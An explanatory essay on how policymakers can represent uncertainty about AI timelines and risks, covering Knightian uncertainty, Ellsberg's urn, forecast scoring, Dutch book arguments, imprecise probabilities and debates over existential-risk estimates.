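# Representing uncertainty about AI timelines and capabilities in policy: risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

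## Risk, Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on guesses about which abilities AI systems will gain, when they will gain them, and what will follow once people use them. Economists, philosophers and planners distinguish several kinds of uncertainty. In the simplest kind, risk, one can list the outcomes and give each a probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, one can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for the probabilities. Deep uncertainty also covers cases where the parties to a decision cannot agree on how the world works or on what they want. Under ignorance, some outcomes are missing from the list because nobody has thought of them.

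The practical problem is timing. Suppose a ministry is drafting a law that requires a company to get a licence before releasing any AI system that can do all the work of the company's own research staff. If such systems are two years away, the ministry has to act now, since passing the law and staffing a licensing office could easily take that long. If they are twenty years away, a law passed now would leave the office nearly idle for most of two decades, with a legal definition written for much older systems. If they are never built, the law will have costs but no benefits.

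The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes 2003 guidance from the US budget office that federal agencies may consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but that delay also has costs. In principle, an agency should weigh those costs against the benefits of waiting. Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive will usually prevent the agency from making that comparison.

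### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) tried to explain why businesses earn profits when competition should eliminate them over time. His answer depended on separating two ideas that everyday speech blurs. He used "risk" for cases that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that nobody can measure. Bursting bottles are a risk in this sense, because champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of them and include the loss in the price, as they do wages. Fire is also a risk. No owner can tell whether a particular house will burn, but an insurer covering thousands of houses can tell roughly how many will, and the premium turns the danger into a fixed cost.

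One can measure the probability of a case when it belongs to a group of similar cases. One can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it, and estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there is no set of sufficiently similar past decisions to count. The manufacturer will still make an estimate and judge how far to trust it. Knight took that second judgment seriously because people act on it. It looks like a probability because it is a fraction between 0 and 1, but it is not based on a class of instances, and Knight thought it misleading to treat it as an objective chance.

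Textbooks often draw the line between risk and uncertainty more sharply than Knight did. He allowed that nothing is wholly unique, so one can always form a class by relaxing the standard of similarity, for instance by counting all factory extensions. One can also check how often the same person's judgments have been right across all sorts of situations. AI forecasters can do both, by comparing AI with earlier technologies or by checking whose past forecasts have done well. But Knight also conceded that someone who faces a single case, and treats it purely on its own, has no practical reason to care whether the uncertainty is measurable. This concession matters here because a government cannot pool a thousand arrivals of advanced AI the way an insurer pools houses.

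Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave as examples of uncertainty the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and thought the weather only moderately so. People still have to act, he argued, so they behave as if they had multiplied each advantage by its probability and added up the results. He was describing a habit, and he was critical of economic theories that treated it as knowledge.

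### Two urns

Uncertainty can come from randomness in the world (aleatory uncertainty) or from a lack of knowledge about it (epistemic uncertainty). Knight gives the example of two men drawing from an urn of red and black balls. One knows that there are three red balls for every black one, while the other knows only that both colours are present. The first man puts the chance of drawing red at 75%. The second, if he has to bet, can do no better than 50%. The first man is uncertain only because the draw is random. The second is also uncertain because he doesn't know the mix, which he could find out by counting the balls.

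Tests of AI systems and reporting duties on companies can reduce a lack of knowledge, so a ministry may find them worth paying for before it decides, but no amount of testing reduces true randomness. The two are hard to separate in practice, and Knight noted that if everything has a cause, someone who knew enough would see no randomness in the draw.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, used another urn to show that lack of knowledge changes how people choose. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red; the other sixty are black or yellow in a mix nobody discloses. A player first chooses between two bets:

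- $100 if the ball is red
- $100 if the ball is black

Most people take red. The player then chooses between two more:

- $100 if the ball is red or yellow
- $100 if the ball is black or yellow

Most people now choose black or yellow. Each choice seems sensible, but no single set of probabilities is consistent with both. Preferring red in the first pair implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring black or yellow in the second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

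In a thought experiment that Ellsberg put to colleagues and seminar audiences, with no money at stake, most players preferred bets whose odds they knew, though a minority preferred the unknown odds. The chance of drawing red was exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of black or yellow was exactly 2/3, while the chance of red or yellow could be anything from 1/3 to 1. The result carried weight because the statistician Leonard Savage was among those who broke the rules of his own theory, then the leading theory of rational choice, in which a reasonable person's preferences always reveal one probability for each event. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) called such situations ambiguous and described the typical player as cautious, someone who does not expect the worst but acts as if it were somewhat more likely than their best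 estimate. The debate over assigning probabilities to AI's future is partly about whether such caution is wise or mistaken.

The urn also shows that uncertainty can have limits. Nobody knows the chance of black, but it cannot exceed 2/3. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and treats it as a continuum. A chance known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is effectively risk, and one known only to lie between 1% and 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

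### Deep uncertainty and ignorance

People planning decades ahead, unlike Ellsberg's players, often disagree about the situation they face. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study that used global sustainable development as its test problem, defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probability distributions for the key variables in those models, and the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's current page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the same three parts.

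Because the definition includes the words "cannot agree on", deep uncertainty can exist even when each person has a precise probability. If one of the ministry's advisers gives an 80% chance that AI will soon automate AI research and another gives 5%, each could treat the matter as one of risk. But the minister, who has to answer to both and cannot say which is right, faces deep uncertainty. The third part of the definition adds a difficulty that better forecasting would not resolve, since two parties might accept the same forecast of cheaper goods and fewer jobs and disagree about whether to welcome it.

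Under ignorance, decision-makers have not considered some of the possible outcomes. Ellsberg's urn does not raise this problem, because the possible colours of the ball are known. Knight acknowledged events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, but gave them only a sentence. More recent philosophy treats them in terms of awareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson call people aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the decision as things stand, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this demanding standard, an official who read about a danger years ago but would not now bring it to mind is unaware of it.

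Steele and Stefánsson observe that people do seem to learn in which situations they are likely to be surprised by something they had not thought of. A ministry may therefore have grounds to expect a surprise, more so with a new technology than with an old one, even though it cannot say what the surprise will be or plan for it specifically.

| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | An example from AI |
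|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Listed | Well founded | How many of a chatbot's answers to a familiar type of question will be wrong next month |
| Knightian uncertainty | Listed | No sound basis | Whether a licensing law will drive developers abroad |
| Deep uncertainty | Listed in part, or valued differently by different parties | Unknown or in dispute | How far automated research will speed up AI progress, when experts use rival models |
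| Ignorance | Some missing | None for the missing outcomes | A harmful use that nobody has yet imagined |

Usage varies between fields. Some decision theorists say "under ignorance" when they mean only that probabilities are missing. New information can also turn ignorance into Knightian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty into risk, which is one of the better reasons for a government to wait when waiting has few downsides.

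### What is uncertain about AI

"Uncertainty about AI" combines at least four questions: when AI will gain some ability, what kind of ability it will be, how widely it will be used, and what effects that use will have. Some of these may be more uncertain than others.

Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, a philosophical study of policy for AI in the public sector, argues that some technological advances are predictable. Money and policy aimed at a particular technology tend to produce the expected advances, and some machines, such as the combustion engine, improved in small and fairly regular steps. The social consequences are much harder to predict. Few people foresaw how the telephone or the Internet would change daily life. Nordström distinguishes not knowing what is the case from not knowing what is possible, and finds both in AI. A system may base its decisions on a pattern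 in its data that its designers never meant it to use, and explaining this afterwards does not help anyone who had to foresee it. Nordström was writing about systems with narrow tasks, but the argument looks stronger for systems with broad ones, because their possible uses are harder to list.

Even a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive depends on which abilities the term covers. AGI roughly means AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work, but definitions differ, so two forecasters who give different dates may be predicting different things. A date can have a usable probability only once someone has specified what would count as AGI.

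One person can consistently hold probabilities for some of the four and none for the rest. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will gain a certain ability by 2034 and, if it does, a 60% chance that companies will adopt it widely by 2040. The official declines to say how likely it is that wide use will cause a lasting fall in employment. The first two estimates still limit the answer. The chance of arrival followed by wide use is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of a lasting fall in employment by this route is between 0 and 30%. This is bounded uncertainty in Sunstein's sense. The bound applies only to this effect, not to those the official hasn't thought to ask about.

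### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability distribution over years, which forecasters summarize with three dates. A forecaster who gives a 10th percentile of 2029, a median of 2034 and a 90th percentile of 2060 sees a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, a 50% chance by the end of 2034, and a 10% chance of arrival after 2060 or never.

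The median is the date by which the ability is as likely as not to have arrived, not the year it will happen. In this example, 40% of the probability falls in the five years after 2029, and another 40% in the twenty-six years after 2034. The early tail may matter most to a ministry that needs three years to set up a licensing office, because it has a one-in-ten chance of being barely ready or too late if the ability arrives by 2029. Forecasters who think the ability may never arrive have to put some probability on "never". If that probability exceeds 10%, the forecast has no 90th percentile date.

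Timelines can also move without anyone having made a mistake. If the ability has not arrived by the end of 2029, the forecaster removes the 10% probability assigned to arrival by then and rescales the rest. The chance of arrival by the end of 2034 becomes 40/90, about 44%, so the median moves later.

Some forecasts are conditional: they hold only if something else happens. A forecaster might give a 60% chance of arrival by 2034 if spending on AI keeps growing, and 20% if it stalls. To get an overall figure one needs the chance of each condition. With a 75% chance of continued growth, the sum is

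0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50.

Someone who quotes the 60% and drops the "if" has overstated the forecast by ten percentage points.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecast scoring is a modern version of Knight's suggestion to tabulate a person's past judgments. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

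The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For yes-or-no questions in its common form, one counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts that from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens:

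[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.16.

Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A bolder forecaster who leaned the same way on each event but stated certainty (100%, 0% and 100%) would score (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33, which is worse, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

It also makes honesty the best strategy. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and this is lowest when q equals p. Shading the number up to sound alarming, or down to sound moderate, worsens the score the forecaster should expect. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so scores from different publications are not always comparable.)

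Both measures need many outcomes. If seven out of ten forecasts made at 70% come true, that is weak evidence about the forecaster, since luck could easily have produced five or nine. A forecast about 2060 cannot be scored until long after the ministry has decided. The ministry can look at the forecaster's record on questions that have already closed, but Knight observed that we trust people's judgment within a more or less defined field. A good record of forecasting elections a year ahead may not carry over to forecasting the abilities of machines that nobody has built.

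## Arguments for and against assigning probabilities to AI's future

A good forecasting record is one reason to trust a probability, but many statisticians and economists think people should assign probabilities even where no record exists. They argue that people who act under uncertainty treat some outcomes as likelier than others, and that their choices will conflict unless those judgments follow the rules of probability.

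### Bets and consistency

In the 1920s and 1930s the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti each proposed measuring belief by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a bet pays $100 if, by the end of 2035, an AI system can do all the work of a company's research staff. If an official would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet for $40, the official's degree of belief that this will happen is 40%.

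A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an official names fair prices for three bets on when advanced AI will arrive, each paying $100 if correct: $30 for arrival by the end of 2030, $30 for 2031 to 2035, and $50 for any time up to the end of 2035. None of these prices looks foolish by itself. But a bookmaker can sell the official the first two bets for $60 and buy the third from the official for $50. If AI arrives by the end of 2035, the official collects $100 on one bet and owes $100 on another, and if it doesn't, no bet pays out, so the official loses $10 either way.

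| Official's bet | Arrival by end of 2030 | Arrival 2031–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "by 2030" for $30 | +$70 | −$30 | −$30 |
| Buys "2031–2035" for $30 | −$30 | +$70 | −$30 |
| Sells "by 2035" for $50 | −$50 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Together the two short periods cover the long one, so the official has priced the same thing at both $60 and $50, and the bookmaker keeps the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker can construct a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss whenever that person's prices break the rules of probability. If the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

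This is weak as an argument about money, because the official can refuse to bet, and would be certain to gain $10 if a bookmaker reversed all three bets. Ramsey and de Finetti took the sure loss as a sign of a kind of inconsistency in the beliefs themselves.

In 1954 Savage, whose theory Ellsberg's urn later challenged, extended the approach from bets to choices of every kind. He began with rules for preferences. The two that matter most here are completeness, which requires a person to rank any two options or judge them equally good, and the sure-thing principle, which requires the person to ignore any event in which both options have the same result. Most of Ellsberg's players break the sure-thing principle because the prize for yellow sways them, although it is the same under both bets in each pair. Savage proved that anyone who obeys these and a few further rules chooses as if they had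 given every event a single probability, weighted the value of each result by that probability, and picked the option with the highest total. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, note that economists came to treat this as the only rational way to decide, although Savage did not intend it for every kind of uncertainty.

### The odds implied by a policy

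Officials don't trade bets on AI, but they do choose policies, and a policy can imply odds. Suppose a licensing law would cost $1 billion, and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the AI system it covers arrives within five years and none if it doesn't. On average the law pays for itself if

p × $20 billion > $1 billion, that is, if p > 5%.

A minister who rejects the law because it isn't worth the money is acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if they never state a probability. Leaving it unstated makes the judgment harder for others to challenge. This is probably the best practical argument for stating probabilities, and it applies to inaction as much as to action.

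But the minister's choice shows only that p is at most 5%, and only if the minister accepts the two dollar figures and decides by expected value. A minister who rejects the law for fear of lawsuits, or supports it at any price to avoid the worst case, reveals nothing about p.

### The premise that defenders of Knightian uncertainty reject

De Finetti's argument assumes that if you are unwilling to buy a bet at some price, you must be happy to sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities describes it. This assumption is completeness applied to bets. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned it in 1961, and thirty years later Peter Walley built a full theory of statistical inference without it.

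Without the assumption, the official can have one price for buying a bet and a higher price for selling it. The official might pay up to $20 for the bet on arrival by 2035 but sell it only for $60 or more. For the opposite bet, on no arrival by 2035, the matching prices are $40 and $80. A bookmaker who sells the official both bets collects at most $60 and pays out $100. One who buys both pays at least $140 for a certain $100. No Dutch book is possible, even though the official has only a range of probabilities, from 20% to 60%. The argument therefore still requires the official to be consistent, but it no longer requires a single probability.

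One reply is that a government, unlike a bettor, cannot abstain, because passing no law is also a choice. On this view, whatever the government chooses shows that its preferences are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) answers with the philosopher Mark Kaplan's distinction between being indifferent and being undecided, and with a test that separates the two. Suppose an official can say only that the chance of arrival is between 2% and 30%, so the licensing law's net benefit lies anywhere from a loss of $0.6 billion to a gain of $5 billion. If the licensing office became a million dollars cheaper to run, an official whose precise probability had made them exactly indifferent would now favour the law, but the undecided official would still be undecided. Both have to vote, so a vote alone does not show that an official holds a precise probability.

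The fact that governments must act does not restore de Finetti's premise that a person must announce a price for a bet and then take whichever side an opponent picks. A minister has to choose between a law and no law, but does not set the costs of either option or let an opponent make the choice.

A government that declines to assign a single probability needs some other way of settling the undecided cases. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* replaces completeness with inertia, the rule that one leaves the status quo only for something one prefers to it. Gilboa and colleagues describe this approach and a second, which keeps a complete ranking but builds caution into it, for instance by comparing worst cases. They illustrate both with a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be about to acquire nuclear weapons. If experts disagree, and war is the best choice at a probability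 of 90% but not at 20%, they think it irrational to pick 90% and proceed as if it were known. The government could treat peace as the default or plan for the worst, but they consider neither fully rational. For AI, the default is itself in dispute because the technology keeps changing while the law stays the same, so people may take the status quo to mean either the present rules or the present level of risk.

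Gilboa and colleagues also point out that consistency is a weak requirement. A person who begins with zero probability that smoking is harmful, and therefore never changes their mind, breaks none of Savage's rules. Similarly, one official can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 99%, and no bookmaker can exploit either of them. An even split is not a safe answer for someone who knows nothing, because the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. A listener who has never met two technical terms in a lecture's title could give a 50% chance that everything in the first category belongs to the second. The same listener could instead divide the possibilities into four (the first category contains the second, the second contains the first, they overlap, or they don't) and give each 25%. Choosing between 1% and 99% requires evidence, and the dispute over AI is mainly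 about whether any exists.

### Three possible grounds for an estimate

The best-known criticism of such probabilities concerns existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or something comparably final. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using these forecasts to justify public policy. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to forecasting as research or as help for private companies. They see only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and think each fails.

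One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. Insurers do this for car accidents, and their estimate may vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough for them. Choosing similar cases is harder for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Like Knight, they accept that similarity is a matter of degree.

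A forecaster can also reason from a theory of the process, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts too large for anyone to have seen. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much less well supported than the physics of impacts and doesn't help them estimate the probability of losing control of AI.

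Without a theory, even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate a probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve, and extends the curve to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a three-in-a-billion chance of such an attack over the next fifty years. But the death tolls in the data span about three powers of ten, and the extension needs seven more. If the curve bent very slightly downward, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

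The remaining basis for a probability is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a months-long tournament in late 2022 in which participants could earn money by persuading one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero. Few participants changed their minds. The format of the question can affect the answer even more than who is asked. titotal quotes a survey of college graduates whose median answer to the same question was 2%. Researchers later gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000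 times lower. Experts may be more consistent than these members of the public, but answers that change this much with the format can hardly be measuring anything.

### Whether a track record could help

Forecasters often reply that people whose past judgments have proved right don't have to explain their new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor share Knight's doubt that such skill carries over to a very different field, and add a mathematical argument that scoring cannot in practice detect people who exaggerate rare dangers. They consider two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except when it is below 1%, and then gives 1%. The first is better, but they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show this reliably with a logarithmic score, and about a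 trillion with the Brier score.

Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and the noise from all the others hides the difference. Looking at the rare events alone works much better. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If the 1% were right, about five should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Almost certainly none will happen, which will be strong evidence that 1% was too high. The claim that nobody could ever detect this bias is therefore too strong. But forecasters don't have 500 events that resemble the loss of control over an advanced AI, which is the earlier problem of comparable cases.

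### What a state owes to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than private investors, who can act on a hunch. They appeal to the liberal principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The greater a rule's burden, and the more unevenly it falls, the stronger the justification must be. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and modify. The ban would burden companies and researchers who rely on such models, and if they were told only that "forecasters think the risk is 3%", they would have no reason they could examine for themselves.

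Because the stakes are so large, small differences in the estimated probability of extinction matter. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Most people would call both chances small, but an official who bases policy on expected deaths would choose very different policies for each. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to set aside such calculations and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

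Some readers replied that the same uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. One commenter accepted their advice to choose policies that help if the risk is low, and asked why the policies should not also have to help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor justify treating the two sides differently by arguing that those who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle about the use of state power, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. The people an AI accident would harm have not consented to the risk, and someone who gives their safety as much weight as developers' freedom could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about the estimates and still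 support restrictions.

A staff member at Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, defended stated probabilities on the grounds that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers and let a forecaster claim afterwards to have been right. A forecaster who gives a number is easier to correct. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the site together gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure had reached 70% by 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Newspapers in those weeks published confident articles on both sides of the question.

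Numbers can also show what two people really disagree about. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%. Asked whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid within five years, the first says 1% and the second 80%. If it happens, the first would raise the chance of catastrophe to 5% and the second to 12%. Consistency then fixes what they must believe if five years pass without an attack:

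- First adviser: (0.001 − 0.01 × 0.05) / 0.99 ≈ 0.05%
- Second adviser: (0.10 − 0.80 × 0.12) / 0.20 = 2%

The advisers' estimates began a hundredfold apart. An attack would narrow the gap to a little over twofold, and the absence of one would narrow it to about fortyfold. A minister who hears only that one adviser is worried and the other isn't learns none of this. But events will test only the forecasts of the attack. How much an attack should change anyone's view of a catastrophe remains a judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to it. Stating a probability doesn't prevent misunderstanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

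### Two conventions for reporting beliefs

Part of the disagreement may come from people using the same percentage for different things. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, by the AI researcher Ngo (2023), describes two conventions for discussing unprecedented events. Under inside-view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies, while under Knightian norms they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Ngo is willing to put a number on Knightian uncertainty, and uses the term more broadly than Knight did, to include outcomes that nobody has thought of. For example, a person trying two hundred years ago to predict the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science then known and still missed computer science.

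A little arithmetic shows how far the conventions can diverge. Let m be the probability that a person's model gives, t the person's trust in the model, and b the probability the person would fall back on without it. Under Knightian norms the person reports

t × m + (1 − t) × b.

Two people might share a model that gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and both fall back on 5% if the model is wrong. The one who is 80% confident in the model reports 73%, while the one who is 20% confident reports 22%. Someone following inside-view norms would report 90%. According to Ngo, the listener takes "90%" as a claim to have allowed for every unknown, objects that nobody can predict the future so well, and never asks about the reasons. Ngo found that this happened repeatedly in debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who considers AI catastrophe very likely. Ngo suggests describing the model first, for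 instance by saying that one sees very few plausible paths to survival, and stating how much doubt any number includes.

One commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that doubting a model doesn't necessarily lower the estimate of risk. If the fallback in the example is 60% instead of 5%, the person who barely trusts the model still reports 66%. Much of the disagreement is then about b, or what one should expect from a powerful new technology before looking at any details. Knightian norms can also inflate estimates of small risks. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

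Ngo thinks the difference in norms rarely affects what people should do, except that those who expect many unknowns will put more effort into preparing for surprises. That may be true of researchers choosing projects. But a minister considering a measure that is justified only if the probability is above 50% would get opposite advice from the people who report 73% and 22%, even though they share a model.

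### Dated abilities and one-off catastrophes

The case for probabilities is much stronger when the forecast concerns a specified ability by a specified date. A bet on such a forecast can be settled, so de Finetti's betting prices are meaningful. Forecasters can draw on earlier abilities as comparable cases, and later events can show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of this kind but object to the definitions used. In 2024 the forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think does not even show whether AI can replace workers. A narrower definition makes the probability sounder but less useful to a labour ministry.

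The betting argument does not work for extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. Consistency still constrains forecasts somewhat, since a forecaster who thinks extinction is more likely by 2050 than by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever the evidence. But consistency cannot determine how high the probability should be, and Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right that neither counting past cases nor theory can do so at present.

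One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to break it into a chain of steps, some of which can be checked. This shows readers where the number comes from, but the method is easy to misuse. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had to clear six hurdles, each with a 50% chance (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%). Such hurdles are rarely independent. If clearing one had raised the chance of clearing the next to 80%, the result would have been 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe that multiply the probabilities of a series of steps can make the same mistake, and few of the later steps have ever happened, so there is little evidence to check their estimates against.

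The argument from implied odds applies to catastrophes, but the probability of extinction then matters less than one might expect. Suppose a government will spend up to $10 million to save a life. A $1 billion measure certain to prevent extinction would then be worth buying if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 80 million, and even the survey's median of 1 in 30 million is higher than that. No real measure is certain to work, so the minister has to estimate whether it would raise or lower the risk, and by how much. Restricting open models might keep dangerous tools from criminals, or it might leave defenders with fewer people looking for flaws. If the minister can't tell which effect is larger, agreement on the chance of extinction would not settle whether to restrict the models.

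## Recording ignorance: wide distributions, sets of probabilities, belief and plausibility

A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe may have weighed a lot of evidence or almost none, and the number does not show which. This matters to a minister because research can change a poorly informed estimate far more than a well-informed one. Forecasters can show their doubt by spreading one probability distribution over many years, by keeping a set of distributions instead of choosing one, or by recording the evidence for and against a claim separately.

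### One wide distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which loosely means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median is 2038, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 3 to 100 years away.

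Disagreement among experts is part of the case for wide distributions. If two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time, and a narrow range leaves almost no room for that. Ord also points out that individual experts already have wide distributions, even those known for early dates. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided by US presidential terms, the forecast gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. On these figures, a government that prepared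 only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

The argument from disagreement works best for someone with no special knowledge, such as a minister. A forecaster with better evidence or a better record has less reason to defer to others. Disagreement also doesn't show how wide the distribution should be, and a wide distribution can still shift quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly again.

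Ord imagines a policymaker who understands Kokotajlo's distribution and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when the predicted event will happen. This understates how much the forecast conveys, but Ord prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. The danger is that officials will treat "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date suits them, or to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already under way, when only crude responses will be possible.

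### How much effort early arrival deserves

Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival. People who already work on AI safety may make the opposite mistake and neglect projects that take five years or more to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

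Some readers accept the wide distribution but argue that most effort should still go to preparing for early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and society is less prepared, so each person's work may prevent more harm. A world that resembles the present one is also easier to plan for. Research aimed at the next three years will often still be useful if AI takes fifteen, but a ten-year project may be of no use if AI takes three.

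Suppose an hour of work aimed at early arrival does k times as much good if AI comes early as an hour aimed at late arrival does if AI comes late, and ignore any benefit either has in the other case. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, work aimed at it is better when 0.2 × k > 0.8, that is, when k is more than 4. If the chance is 50%, k only has to be more than 1. The two sides can therefore agree to consider the whole range of arrival dates and still divide their effort very differently, because they disagree about the chance of early arrival or about k.

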